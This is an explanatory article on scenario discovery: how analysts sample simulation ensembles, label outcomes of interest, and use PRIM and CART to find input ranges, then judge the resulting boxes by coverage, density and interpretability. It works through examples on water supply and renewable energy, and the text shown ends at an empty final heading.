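# Scenario discovery with PRIM and CART on simulation ensembles

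## What scenario discovery is and where it came from

Scenario discovery is a method for summarising how a simulation model behaves across many runs. An analyst runs the model repeatedly with varied assumptions, marks the runs that end in an outcome of interest, and uses a search algorithm to find simple ranges of the inputs that produce it. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit policy research institute in the United States, developed the method in the early 2000s. Analysts have since applied it to climate adaptation, health systems, logistics and tourism (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*).

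Suppose a water agency has a thirty-year supply plan and a model of its region with a dozen uncertain inputs, such as demand growth, rainfall and the cost of imported water. Nobody at the agency knows what values these inputs will take, so its analysts run the model 5,000 times with a different combination each time. The plan meets demand in some runs and falls short in others. The agency's board wants to know under what conditions it falls short, which it cannot learn from the average result or a single worst case. It needs a sentence of the form "the plan fails when demand grows by more than X and efficiency stays below Y".

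### Runs, ensembles and boxes

A *run* is one execution of the model with one combination of input values, which is one row of the agency's table. The *ensemble* is the full set of runs of one model under varied inputs. A *case of interest* is a run whose outcome meets a condition the analyst has set, such as a shortage in more than three of the thirty years. The condition can also pick out good results. A *box* is a region of input space defined by ranges on some of the inputs. A run falls inside the box only if it satisfies all of those ranges, and the other inputs may take any value in the sampled range.

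With two inputs, a box is a rectangle. For example, a plot might show demand growth on the horizontal axis and water-use efficiency on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. Each run is a dot, filled if it is a case of interest and hollow if it is not. Most of the filled dots are in the lower right, where growth is high and efficiency is low, and a few are scattered elsewhere. A rectangle with its left edge at 0.5 and its top edge at 0.4 contains most of the filled dots and a few hollow ones. This box is defined as "growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4".

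Those ranges come from an invented dataset that Bryant (2009) used to explain the idea in a conference talk, *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*. The example also had a second box, with growth between 0.25 and 0.4 and efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9, because different combinations of inputs can produce the same outcome. A larger box catches more of the filled dots (higher coverage) but usually includes more hollow ones (lower density). A person can balance the two by eye in two dimensions but not in twelve, so analysts use an algorithm, usually the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which trims thin slices off the input space, or classification and regression trees (CART), which repeatedly split it in two.

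### Starting from the outcome

The word "scenario" comes from an older practice, which Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research*, trace to Herman Kahn at RAND after the Second World War. Kahn used the word for stories that described the future as if written by people living in it. In France, Gaston Berger was developing a similar method, in which planners described a desirable future and used it to guide public policy. Several large companies, of which Shell is the best known, took up scenario planning in the 1960s. In a common modern version, which Guivarch and colleagues call story-and-simulation, stakeholders and experts write storylines, then modellers translate them into numerical inputs and run their models.

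*Scenario discovery* (2025), a university lecture that draws on a 2010 paper by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert, lists several uses for scenarios of this kind: they capture decision makers' imagination, are meant to reduce overconfidence, and make it easier for a group to consider a future it would prefer to ignore. The lecture also lists the usual complaints: outsiders often see the choice of scenarios as arbitrary or biased, and it is hard to pick in advance a handful that will matter to the policy in question.

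A workshop at the water agency might settle on a "dry future" and a "boom future" because people in the region worry about drought and growth. If the plan copes with drought and fails only when high growth coincides with low efficiency, these scenarios could miss the failure, because they include high growth but not low efficiency. Scenario discovery reverses the order of work. The analyst starts with an ensemble covering many combinations of conditions, picks out the runs in which the plan fails, and looks for the conditions those runs share. Any storyline comes last, as a description of a box that the search has found.

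Scenario discovery still relies on people's judgement to decide which inputs to vary, how widely to vary them and what counts as failure, and a box cannot include an input that nobody built into the model. But these choices are recorded in the set-up of the analysis, so a critic can change one and repeat the search. That is much harder to do with a workshop's choice of two storylines.

### From combat models to water plans

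The method grew out of an argument about what simulation models are for. RAND's work for the US military relied on computer models of combat, and *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) described what tended to go wrong with such models. The paper includes an invented story in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff commission the ultimate combat simulation. The model grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of input parameters. Each case takes so long to set up that only a few can be run, and nobody can say with confidence why the model produced a given result. The project eventually collapses, and work begins on its successor.

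Bankes traced the trouble to the lack of experimental checks, rather than to size or poor software. Digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions were also very large, and some were written with primitive tools, but they had been highly successful because experimenters could check their predictions. A combat model can't be tested this way, because nobody can repeat a world war. For systems like that, Bankes proposed that analysts treat a run as a computational experiment, which yields information about the model, and not as a prediction. Many such experiments, on several rival models if need be, can support reasoning of the form "if we assume this, then that follows". People have to establish outside the model whether that reasoning bears on the real problem.

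The standard statement of this approach is Bankes's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (*Operations Research*, 1993). Bankes used "ensemble" more broadly than the definition above, to include different plausible models as well as different inputs to one model. There are infinitely many possible models and cases, so the main difficulty is choosing which to examine. *Validation of exploratory modeling*, another RAND paper, therefore argued that researchers who cannot validate a model have to validate their research strategy: how they specified the ensemble, how they sampled from it, and how they reasoned from the results to their conclusions.

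The conditions that call for this approach are now called *deep uncertainty*. Guivarch and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Lempert, define uncertainty as deep when experts lack, or decision-makers dispute, at least one of three things: a model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the main variables, and the value of each possible outcome. The water agency could face all three. Hydrologists may dispute how warming affects rainfall, nobody may have a defensible probability for a doubling of demand, and farmers and city residents may disagree about whose shortage is worse. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) addressed such policy problems over very long horizons in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They started from the premise that long-range predictions had failed so often that policymakers had largely stopped weighing the distant consequences of what they decide.

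Exploratory modelling leaves an analyst with a very large table of results to interpret. Groves and Lempert (2007) provided a method for doing so in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*. In their work on water management in California, they applied statistical analysis to data from multiple model runs and chose as scenarios the cases that mattered most to decision makers' choices. Lempert, Bryant and Bankes (2008) then compared PRIM and CART for finding such scenarios. By 2009 Bryant had released sdtoolkit, an R package for the same task. Bryant (2009) describes it as meant for databases of hundreds to millions of input combinations.

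Later authors usually cite Bryant and Lempert's 2010 paper, *Thinking inside the box*, for the method as a whole. The subtitle describes the approach as "participatory" and "computer-assisted", and both words fit how the search works. As Lempert (2020) describes in lecture slides, the algorithm reports many candidate boxes, each with its own mix of coverage, density and simplicity, and people choose among them. Bryant said in a talk that people have to choose because the three qualities generally conflict and no all-purpose formula exists for trading them off. An agency that must explain its plan to the public may prefer a box with two conditions to a more exact one with six.

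### The place of the method in robust decision making

RAND researchers built scenario discovery as one step in a larger procedure called *robust decision making*, in which analysts seek a policy that performs acceptably over a wide range of plausible futures rather than one that is optimal for a single best guess. They run a candidate policy through the ensemble, use scenario discovery to find where it fails, look for changes that would reduce the failures, and test the revised policy in the same way. If the agency's plan fails when growth is above 0.5 and efficiency is below 0.4, the agency might add a conservation programme that starts automatically once demand passes a set level. Analysts then run a second ensemble to see whether the box has shrunk or the plan now fails somewhere else.

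This origin explains a narrow definition that still appears in the literature. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define scenarios as sets of future states of the world in which proposed policies miss their goals. Others have since broadened the definition. Guivarch and colleagues refer more generally to "outcomes of interest". The search doesn't require a policy, only a model, an ensemble and a rule for classifying the runs.

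Accounts of the procedure divide it up in slightly different ways, but the work comes down to five steps:

1. **Sample.** The analyst chooses a range for every uncertain input and runs the model on many combinations drawn from those ranges. The search treats the model as a black box, so any type of simulation will do.
2. **Label.** The analyst sets the condition that makes a run a case of interest. In the simplest version this is a threshold on one output.
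3. **Search.** An algorithm looks for boxes in which cases of interest are concentrated, and the analyst picks from what it finds.
4. **Test.** The analyst checks that the box is more than an accident of the sample, for example by seeing whether the search finds it again in a different part of the data.
5. **Present.** The analyst puts the box into words and takes it to the people who have to decide.

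Analysts rarely go through the steps only once. Ter Horst and colleagues cite studies that repeated the whole process for different outcomes, and others that repeated the search on the same ensemble for more detail.

### How it differs from forecasting and sensitivity analysis

Unlike a forecast, a box has no probability attached. The analyst chooses the ranges over which the runs are spread, and those ranges need not reflect how likely anything is. In the two-input example, suppose the analyst samples both inputs evenly between 0 and 1. The box with growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4 then contains about 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of the runs. If a colleague thinks growth could go as high as 2 and widens the range to match, growth above 0.5 takes up three quarters of the range, and the box's share of the runs rises to 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%. The region is in no more danger than before, since only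 the sampling range has changed. Both ensembles support the conditional statement that, in this model, the plan usually fails if growth is above 0.5 and efficiency is below 0.4.

After the search, analysts can work out how probable the box would have to be to change the decision, and people can use that threshold even if they disagree about the probability. Suppose a stronger plan costs an extra $20 million and prevents a $100 million loss that the current plan suffers only inside the box. On expected cost, the stronger plan is worth buying if the chance of ending up in the box is above 20%. Two board members who put that chance at 30% and 60% can both vote for it without settling their disagreement. This is the practical argument for leaving probabilities out of the search. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes the broader case that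 under deep uncertainty, analysis based on predictions can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. The argument for leaving probabilities out is weaker where good ones exist, because omitting them discards information.

Scenario discovery is less sharply distinct from sensitivity analysis, which relates uncertainty in a model's inputs to uncertainty in its outputs. Sensitivity analysis typically produces a ranking in which, for example, growth matters most, efficiency comes second and the price of imported water hardly matters. The agency can use the ranking to decide what to study further, but the board can't use it to see when the plan fails, because it doesn't include the thresholds of 0.5 for growth and 0.4 for efficiency. Simpler forms of sensitivity analysis, which change one input at a time, can also miss a combination of inputs that causes failure. Suppose growth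 starts at 0.45 and efficiency at 0.5. Raising growth to its maximum doesn't make the plan fail, because efficiency is still above 0.4, and cutting efficiency to zero doesn't either, because growth is still below 0.5. The run enters the box only if both change. Global methods, which vary all the inputs at once, can detect that growth and efficiency interact, but they still usually produce a score for each input or group of inputs.

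Ter Horst and colleagues point out that some authors nevertheless class scenario discovery as a form of sensitivity analysis, and others as vulnerability analysis. The first label is defensible if sensitivity analysis is defined broadly, since a box describes how outputs depend on inputs. But Bankes had already called "sensitivity analysis" something of a misnomer for exploratory work, partly because such work may involve several models, and partly because modellers tended to treat sensitivity analysis as a spot check after the real modelling was done. In exploratory modelling, the main purpose of running the model is to find out how the results change with the assumptions.

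## Building the ensemble and labelling the outcomes of interest

PRIM and CART work on a table in which each row holds one run's inputs and its label. Before either can start, the analyst has to decide which inputs to vary and how widely, how many runs to make, and which runs to mark as cases of interest. Each decision affects which boxes the search can find.

### Inputs and their ranges

The *Scenario discovery* lecture recommends holding the candidate strategy constant while the uncertain inputs vary. If the water agency also varied the size of its new reservoir, a box might be defined by "low rainfall and a small reservoir", which mixes a condition the agency can't control with a choice it can make.

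Ranges for some inputs can be drawn from published estimates. Bryant and Lempert (2010) tested a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, list the study's nine inputs, which include a biofuel production cost of $67 to $134 per unit and a shift in the oil supply curve of up to 10% either way. For other inputs, the range is closer to a convention. Torres Lahoz, Lima Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, studied whether street greenery would reduce stress in Copenhagen, and varied the shares of the street view taken up by buildings and by people from 50% to 150% of their current values.

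In *Simulation‐based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024) set ranges for 20 inputs to a model of a fictional protest movement. They began with the literature and the model's design, then looked for ranges that produced interesting and diverse behaviour. This is a good way to learn what a model can do, but the share of runs showing any one behaviour then depends partly on the analysts' choice of ranges that gave varied behaviour.

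A range that is too narrow can hide a condition. If every sampled value of demand growth is above 0.5, growth will never appear in a box, even if the plan would be safe below 0.5. IMMM-SFA's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of two scenarios in which energy demand rises by 5% and by 30%, the second with dire consequences. Only runs between the two can show where those consequences begin. Very wide ranges are also a problem, because doubling the range of three inputs shrinks a fixed region that depends on them to an eighth of its former share of the runs.

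Large models may force the analyst to group inputs. *Building SSPs for climate policy analysis* (Rozenberg, Guivarch and colleagues, 2014) reduced the many parameters of a world energy and economy model to seven drivers with two or three settings each. Combining all the settings gave 288 cases, of which 286 remained after one model run stopped early. One driver, "energy sobriety", combines household habits, the freight needs of industry and the pace of efficiency gains. If a box includes high energy sobriety, the reader can't tell which of these assumptions mattered. Because the driver has only two settings, the reader also can't tell at what level the effect begins.

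### Spreading the runs, and on what scale

Latin hypercube sampling is the usual method when inputs are continuous. It divides each input's range into as many equal intervals as there are runs, takes one value from each interval, and then combines the values of the different inputs at random.

Analysts spread runs evenly because they don't know beforehand where the edges of a box will lie, and an algorithm can place an edge accurately only if there are runs close by on both sides. Like the ranges, the spread need not reflect how likely any value is, but analysts who have defensible probability distributions can draw from those instead. *Representing Socio‐Economic Uncertainty in Human System Models* (2022), for example, pairs scenario discovery with traditional Monte Carlo analysis.

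Whether runs are spread evenly depends on the scale. Suppose the price of imported water ranges from $0.10 to $10 per cubic metre, and the plan fails whenever it is above $1. Even sampling on a linear scale puts the same number of runs in each one-dollar interval. On a logarithmic scale, it puts the same number in each tenfold interval, so half the runs fall between $0.10 and $1. The table shows how the choice of scale affects the base rate, density (the share of runs in a box that are cases of interest) and coverage (the share of all cases of interest that the box contains).

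| | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 91% | 50% |
| Density of the box "price above $0.50" | 95% | 77% |
| Coverage of the box "price above $2" | 89% | 70% |

Both columns use the same model, plan and boxes. A logarithmic scale makes sense when people disagree about an input's order of magnitude, and a linear one when they know it to within a modest margin, as with the 10% shift in oil supply. A logarithmic range cannot include zero. If neither scale is clearly right, the analyst can build the ensemble both ways and compare the boxes. Readers need to know both the scale and the range to interpret the scores.

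### How many runs

Scenario discovery has no formal minimum number of runs. *PRIM*, a documentation page for the transport-modelling toolkit TMIP-EMAT, describes hundreds or thousands of runs as a decent size. Bryant and Lempert used 882 runs, *Scenario Space Exploration for Robust Energy Planning* uses more than 4,500, and Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen made 20,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 inputs.

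Torres Lahoz and colleagues apply a rule of thumb that relates the number of runs *n* to the number of inputs *k* through *J* = *n*^(1/*k*). *J* is the number of values each input would take if the runs formed a regular grid, and the suggested minimum is between 1.5 and 3. The Copenhagen study used 200 runs with three inputs, so its *J* is 5.8. Bryant and Lempert's ensemble has a *J* of 2.1 and the protest ensemble 1.4. With 46 inputs, even 20,000 runs give only 1.2, and reaching 1.5 would take more than 100 million. The rule is too strict for large models. As ter Horst and colleagues note, a few inputs usually drive most of the behaviour, so covering the others densely adds little. A more direct check is to add runs and see whether the answer changes. Torres Lahoz and colleagues went from 200 runs to 300, which was practical because their model was fast. The amount of greenery needed stayed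 the same, so they kept to 200.

The rule also leaves out the base rate, which often matters more. Suppose the agency makes 1,000 runs and the plan fails in 2% of them, leaving 20 cases of interest. If an input has no effect on failure, the chance that none of the 20 cases falls in the top tenth of its range is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and the same goes for the bottom tenth. Ten such inputs have 20 ends, so on average two or three ends will contain no failures by chance. Trimming those ends raises density without reducing coverage, so a search algorithm will tend to make those cuts. The agency could end up with a box that has two or three meaningless conditions alongside the real ones. With 200 cases of interest, the chance for each end falls below one in a billion.

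The simplest remedy is to run the model more times, since 10,000 runs at the same base rate would give about 200 cases. If the model is too slow for that, a fast statistical approximation can sometimes replace it. The analyst can also loosen the threshold, for example by counting shortages in more than three years instead of more than ten. That gives the search more cases, but the box then describes a milder kind of failure, so the analyst should check whether the severe cases also fall inside it.

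Analysts can also add new runs where they are most useful. Torres Lahoz and colleagues describe a loop that finds a box, adds runs inside it or along its borders, and searches again. Van Droffelaar (2020), in *A dependent sampling approach to Scenario Discovery*, uses earlier runs to steer later ones towards the region of interest. This saves runs when the region is small, but it can miss a second region. On a test problem with 50 inputs and two separate regions, a version that followed a single chain of samples found only one. Targeted runs also over-represent the target region, so the analyst needs a fresh, evenly spread sample, or suitable weights, to calculate base rates and densities for the original ranges.

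### Labels based on thresholds

In the standard two-class version, each run gets a label of true or false. The easiest label to explain is a threshold on one output, and some outputs have an obvious threshold. In TMIP-EMAT's example, a road project counts as a success if its net benefits are above zero, as they are in about 27% of 5,000 runs. A label can also require an output to fall within a range, such as toll-lane traffic moving slower than free-flow speed but faster than 85% of that speed.

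An analyst can join thresholds on several outputs with "and" or "or". Suppose shortages occur in 20% of the agency's runs and cost overruns occur independently in 20%. Requiring both leaves only 4% of the runs as cases of interest. Accepting either gives 36%, but shortages and overruns may have different causes, and one box would then have to describe two unrelated problems. Two separate searches would usually be clearer.

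Analysts should also check whether an input is used directly to calculate the label. Rozenberg and colleagues used the income of the poorest 20% in developing countries to measure how hard it would be to adapt to climate change, and they used their equity driver to calculate that income. Equity mattered for all five of their scenarios. They point out this connection, which makes the result partly a consequence of how the label was defined.

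### Labels based on whole trajectories

Most simulations produce a path over time, which a threshold reduces to one number. *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery* (Steinmann, 2018) gives the example of a model with two possible outputs, a constant line and a wave that oscillates around it. The two have the same average but different maximums, and whether their values match at a single moment depends on the moment chosen. A water plan that fails a little every year and one that collapses in the last decade could likewise get the same label, though they call for different remedies.

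Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020), in *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*, group the runs by the shape of their paths and then look for the range of inputs that produces each group. The protest study extended this to two outputs, the number of protests and the number of experienced protesters. Its five clusters included "Waves", in which an early burst of protest dies down and later returns. The box for Waves had only two conditions, a sharp onset of social tension and new protesters who tire quickly, and 82% of the runs inside it belonged to the cluster.

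Clustering still requires subjective judgement, although Steinmann's thesis presents it as a way to remove that judgement from the analysis. Someone has to choose how to measure the similarity of two paths and how many clusters to form. The protest study used five clusters, partly because of how the later steps of the analysis turned out, while the 2020 paper used six. Clustering also doesn't label the clusters as good or bad, so decision makers have to say which ones worry them.

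The problem of rare outcomes comes up again with small clusters. The smallest cluster in the protest study had 70 runs, and its best box reached a density of only 27%. Size can't fully explain this, because a box for a cluster of 82 runs reached 76%. The smaller cluster may have a shape that no single box fits well.

### Two classes or many

Clustering naturally produces more than two labels, and thresholds can too. Gerst, Wang and Borsuk (2013), in *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change*, extended scenario discovery to several outcome dimensions at once. Rozenberg and colleagues labelled their runs to match the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five standard futures used in climate research. They scored each run on total carbon emissions and on the income of the poorest, then used two thresholds to divide each scale into three parts, each with a third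 of the runs. Four of the pathways are the corners of the resulting three-by-three grid, and SSP2 is the middle.

Using more than two classes helps distinguish SSP3 from SSP4, which are both futures with widespread poverty. When Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen searched the same data, the boxes for both had high inequality but differed on energy behaviour. A two-class label for poverty would have merged the two groups, and the search might have found the inequality but missed the difference in energy behaviour.

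Labelling runs with many classes makes the analysis more complex and leaves fewer runs in each class. SSP2, for example, had 28 runs, and its box caught 13 of them. The usual approach is to run a separate PRIM search for each class, treating all other runs as uninteresting. Because each search ignores the others, boxes for different classes can overlap, and a run in the overlap has two competing explanations. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tried a version of PRIM that handles all classes in one search. Coverage and density are not properly defined for many classes at once, so they scored boxes by how mixed their contents were. This version found good boxes for two of the classes but none for SSP4, which the separate searches had described very well. Two classes are normally enough for a plan that either meets its goals or doesn't, but many classes are worth the added complexity when people want a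 set of contrasting futures.

### Checking the threshold

A threshold on a continuous output can separate runs that are almost the same. If the agency counts a run as a failure when more than 5% of demand goes unmet, a run with 4.9% is a success, but runs with 5.1% and 40% are both failures. If outcomes fall into two groups, say below 2% and above 20%, any threshold in the gap gives the same labels. If they vary smoothly, many runs lie close to the threshold, and moving it a little can move the edges of the box or change which inputs appear in it. A histogram of the output shows which case applies.

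Rozenberg and colleagues tested their own labels in two ways. First, they kept the two outputs but redrew the class boundaries to give the classes equal areas, instead of cutting at one-third shares. SSP1 and SSP5 each kept three of their drivers. Equity was no longer a driver for SSP3 and SSP4, and for SSP2 the equity condition changed from improved to worsened. Second, they replaced both outputs with the economic cost of climate policy and the share of jobs in agriculture. Low-carbon technology then mattered for four pathways instead of one. Only 44 of the 286 runs fell into the same pathway under both pairs of outputs, and the five that stayed in SSP2 had no driver in common. In this study, the choice of outputs affected the results at least as much as the choice of class boundaries, and SSP2, the middle category, was the least stable.

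It is therefore worth repeating the search at two or three thresholds and reporting which conditions persist. Suppose the agency tries thresholds of 3%, 5% and 8% of demand unmet. All three boxes require high growth and low efficiency. The lower limit on growth rises from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6, and the price of imported water appears only at 5%. The agency can then tell its board that the plan is vulnerable to high growth combined with low efficiency, that the limit on growth depends on how much shortage the board will tolerate, and that the evidence on price is weak. It should choose the thresholds before seeing any boxes, preferably with the people who would bear the shortages, and report the number of cases of interest at each one. A higher threshold leaves fewer of these cases, so a condition may disappear at 8% only because there is too little data.

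## Measuring a box by coverage, density and interpretability

Analysts compare candidate boxes on coverage, density and interpretability. Researchers agree on how to calculate coverage and density, which are ratios of counts, but not on how to measure interpretability.

### The formulas

Let *N* be the number of runs in the ensemble, *I* the number of cases of interest, *n* the number of runs inside the box, and *h* the number of cases of interest inside the box. Then:

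- **Coverage** = *h* / *I*, the share of all cases of interest that fall inside the box.
- **Density** = *h* / *n*, the share of runs inside the box that are cases of interest.
- **Mass** = *n* / *N*, the share of all runs that fall inside the box.
- **Base rate** = *I* / *N*, the share of all runs that are cases of interest.

In machine learning, coverage is called recall or sensitivity, density is called precision, and the base rate is called prevalence. Mass corresponds to the share of items that a classifier labels positive, which Powers (2015) calls "bias" in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*.

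The same formulas work for several boxes together, provided each run is counted once. Suppose the water agency's plan fails in 1,000 of 5,000 runs. One box holds 600 runs, including 480 failures, and another holds 400 runs, including 300 failures. If 100 runs, 90 of them failures, lie in both boxes, the two together hold 900 runs and 690 failures. Their joint coverage is 69%, their density 77% and their mass 18%. Adding the two coverages would give 78%, which is too high because it counts 90 failures twice. The leaves of a CART tree never overlap, so their counts can be added directly.

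A short identity links the four quantities. Density times mass is (*h*/*n*) × (*n*/*N*), which equals *h*/*N*. Coverage times base rate is (*h*/*I*) × (*I*/*N*), which also equals *h*/*N*. Therefore:

density × mass = coverage × base rate

The ensemble in Bryant and Lempert's study of renewable energy has 882 runs, 89 of them cases of interest, so the base rate is 10.1%. The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* runs PRIM on these data and reports a box with 45 runs, all of them cases of interest. The box's density is 100%, its mass is 45/882, or 5.1%, and its coverage is 45/89, or 50.6%. Coverage times base rate and density times mass both come to 5.1%, as the identity requires.

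Because density cannot exceed 100%, the identity also limits coverage to at most mass divided by base rate. A box with 5.1% of these runs can therefore cover at most 50.6% of the cases of interest, and the tutorial's box reaches that limit. Similarly, a box with 20% of the runs can't have a density above about 50%, because there are not enough cases of interest to fill it.

### Comparing density with the base rate

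If the plan fails in 90% of all runs, a box with no conditions has a density of 90% and a coverage of 100%, so a density of 90% does not show that a box's conditions help identify failures. Powers describes a similar problem in software that labels words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always labels it a noun gets 100% recall and 90% precision without analysing the sentence.

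Rare outcomes create the opposite difficulty. In *Selecting a classification performance measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) imagine a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, the detector has 99% coverage but only 9% density, because 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

Dividing density by the base rate shows how much the box concentrates the cases of interest. For the box with 45 runs, the ratio is 9.9. But the ratio also depends on how much of the sampled space is safe. Suppose the agency extends its range for demand growth down to include more values where the plan never fails, and doubles the number of runs to keep the same spacing. The box still holds about the same runs, so its coverage and density hardly change. The base rate halves, so the ratio doubles, although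 the agency has learned nothing new about the failures.

### Why the measures conflict

Growing a box never lowers its coverage, because no case of interest leaves it. Its density moves towards the density of the added slice. If cases of interest are common in the middle of a region and become rarer towards its edges, each new slice is less dense than the box, so the box's density falls. Shrinking the box then raises its density, while its coverage falls or stays the same.

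A box can sometimes gain coverage at first without losing density. If the plan fails in every run with growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4, a box with the same efficiency limit that starts at a growth of 0.7 can expand to 0.5 with no loss of density. It takes in successes only if it expands further. In practice, the boundary between failures and successes is often slanted or blurred, so a box starts to include successes at its corners before it includes all the failures.

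Each condition added to a box removes runs, so it can raise density but cannot raise coverage, and it makes the box harder to explain. The table shows four boxes from the tutorial's analysis of the 882 runs. PRIM produced boxes A and B. Box C is box B without its condition on the production cost of cellulosic biofuel, and box D is a leaf of a CART tree.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs inside | 45 | 87 | 95 | 84 |
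| Cases of interest inside | 45 | 67 | 68 | 54 |
| Mass | 5.1% | 9.9% | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Coverage | 50.6% | 75.3% | 76.4% | 60.7% |
| Density | 100% | 77.0% | 71.6% | 64.3% |
| Restricted dimensions | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A restricted dimension is an input whose range in the box is narrower than the range the analyst sampled. Dropping the cost condition from box B leaves it with one fewer restricted dimension and adds eight runs, only one of which is a case of interest. Coverage rises by one percentage point and density falls by five.

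### The Pareto frontier

One box *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The boxes that no other box dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, and an analyst can safely discard the rest.

Whether a box is on the frontier depends on which measures the analyst includes. On coverage and density alone, C dominates D. If the analyst also includes the number of restricted dimensions, D returns to the frontier because it restricts only two, and none of the four boxes dominates another. The whole ensemble is also on the frontier, with 100% coverage and no restricted dimensions, even though it is uninformative. The frontier can therefore rule out dominated boxes, but the analyst still has to choose among the rest.

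A frontier drawn from one search also includes only the boxes that search found. PRIM searches for high density, and CART for groups of runs with unmixed labels. The analyst considers coverage and simplicity only afterwards, when choosing from the results, so part of the trade-off stays unexplored. In *A generalized many‐objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, Kwakkel (2019) instead optimises coverage, density and simplicity together, using an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidate boxes by repeated variation and selection. The resulting boxes were slightly better than those from an improved use of PRIM but took a lot of computing time to find. Kwakkel concluded that both approaches found essentially the same regions, so in that comparison at least, the gaps in PRIM's frontier would not have changed an analyst's conclusions.

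### Combining the measures in one score

A single score would avoid the need to choose. The usual candidate is the F-score, the harmonic mean of coverage and density. Its general form has a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

F = 1 / (*w* / density + (1 − *w*) / coverage)

The standard version sets *w* to 0.5. Applied to the four boxes, three different weights produce three different winners:

| Weight on density | A | B | C | D |
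|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | **0.84** | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | **0.76** | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.75 | **0.76** | 0.61 |

The 882 runs cannot determine which weight is right. Hand and colleagues note that the weights must come from outside considerations, and Powers explains that choosing one amounts to deciding how much false positives matter relative to false negatives. An analyst who reports only the standard F-score has therefore made that judgement, perhaps without noticing. D does not score highest at any weight, because the formula has no term for simplicity.

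The score is also hard to interpret. Coverage and density are both proportions of groups of runs, but their harmonic mean is not the probability of any event. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) converts the score into the number of cases of interest in the box as a share of all runs that are in the box, are cases of interest, or both. For B this is 67 out of 109, or 61%. The new version always ranks boxes in the same order as the standard F-score, so it still implies the same judgement about how serious each type of error is. Ter Horst and colleagues accept that aggregate scores can help with automation, but advise analysts to explore first how the component measures interact on different datasets.

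### Choosing a box for a purpose

Suppose the four boxes had come from the water agency's model, with shortages as the cases of interest. An operations manager wants a list of warning signs. A false alarm takes a few days of staff time, while a missed shortage could leave homes without water, so the manager considers one missed shortage as bad as ten false alarms. A finance director has to justify an expensive desalination plant, which the agency would build as soon as the conditions in the box held. The director considers an unnecessary plant three times as bad as a missed shortage.

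A misses 44 shortages and has no false alarms. B misses 22 and has 20 false alarms, C misses 21 and has 27, and D misses 35 and has 30. On the manager's weights, the totals are 440 for A, 240 for B, 237 for C and 380 for D. The manager should choose C, which narrowly beats B and has one fewer condition. On the director's weights, the totals are 44 for A, 82 for B, 102 for C and 125 for D, so A is clearly best. The manager needs coverage and the director needs density, so a compromise box would serve at least one of them badly. The agency can use both boxes if it labels each with its purpose.

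These totals give every run equal weight, so they estimate expected loss only if the sampled combinations are about equally likely. Likewise, a density of 77% means a 77% chance only if the sampling matched the real probabilities. *Contributing to health system resilience during pandemics via purchasing and supply strategies*, a study of shortages of protective equipment and ventilators, describes high density as certainty in the prediction, but that reading depends on the same condition. If nobody can defend a set of probabilities, the manager and the director can still say which error they mind more and look at the end of the frontier where that error is smaller.

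### Proxies for interpretability

Bryant defined interpretability as "some decreasing function" of the number of boxes and restricted dimensions, and did not specify the function. Ter Horst and colleagues list several proxies in current use, and each can mislead:

- **Restricted dimensions.** This is the usual count for PRIM. It treats all inputs as equally easy to understand. D has only two restricted dimensions, but they are "demand elasticity" and "biomass backstop price", and a board member who does not know these terms can't use the box.
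- **Number of boxes.** More boxes make a longer story. Yet two boxes with two conditions each may be easier to follow than one box with six.
- **Tree depth.** Analysts use this for CART, but a tree can split the same input repeatedly. One leaf in the tutorial's tree has an upper and a lower limit on each of two inputs. It took at least four splits to create, although it restricts only two dimensions.
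- **Variables per rule.** This matters for methods that combine inputs in one condition. Ter Horst and colleagues give an example that multiplies economic growth, fuel price and investment risk by different weights and sets a limit on the combined total. That is a single condition, but it is much harder to explain than a limit on one input.

They also cite advice from the scenario planner Peter Schwartz to use no more than three or four regions, each built on two or three uncertainties. This is a planner's rule of thumb from 1997, before scenario discovery existed. By that standard, C and D are simple enough, but A has twice as many conditions as it should.

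Ter Horst and colleagues say there is little agreement on what interpretability is, and they call for better measures that do not depend on the choice of algorithm. Without such measures, the result of comparing PRIM and CART depends partly on which proxy for interpretability is used. For example, a CART tree that cuts the same two inputs many times does well on the number of restricted dimensions but poorly on the number of boxes.

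### What readers understand

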